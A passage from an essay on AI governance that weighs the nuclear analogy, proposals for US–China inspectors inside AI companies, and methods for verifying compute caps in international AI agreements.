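Critics often object to nuclear comparisons because AI is general-purpose. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even if the two aren't closely alike, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. START I's pace of reduction is a good example of this kind of lesson.

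Other researchers argue that inspection can work. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs and code, and question employees. To look for secret projects, the two governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power each side had declared. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads by hand for decades.

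However, those inspectors saw much less, which helped make the visits acceptable. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies' secrets are easy to steal anyway. They may be right, but a government that tolerates some spying may still refuse to admit inspectors who might spy.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use devices attached to chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Those three could offer some assurance fairly soon, but governments could probably get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. The paper also warns that a rule can be easy to verify and still miss its purpose, which is the strongest point in the category-error objection.

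Its methods are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, the starting cap in the schedule above. By the first deadline, the cap would be less than a twentieth of that, so a much smaller run could break it.
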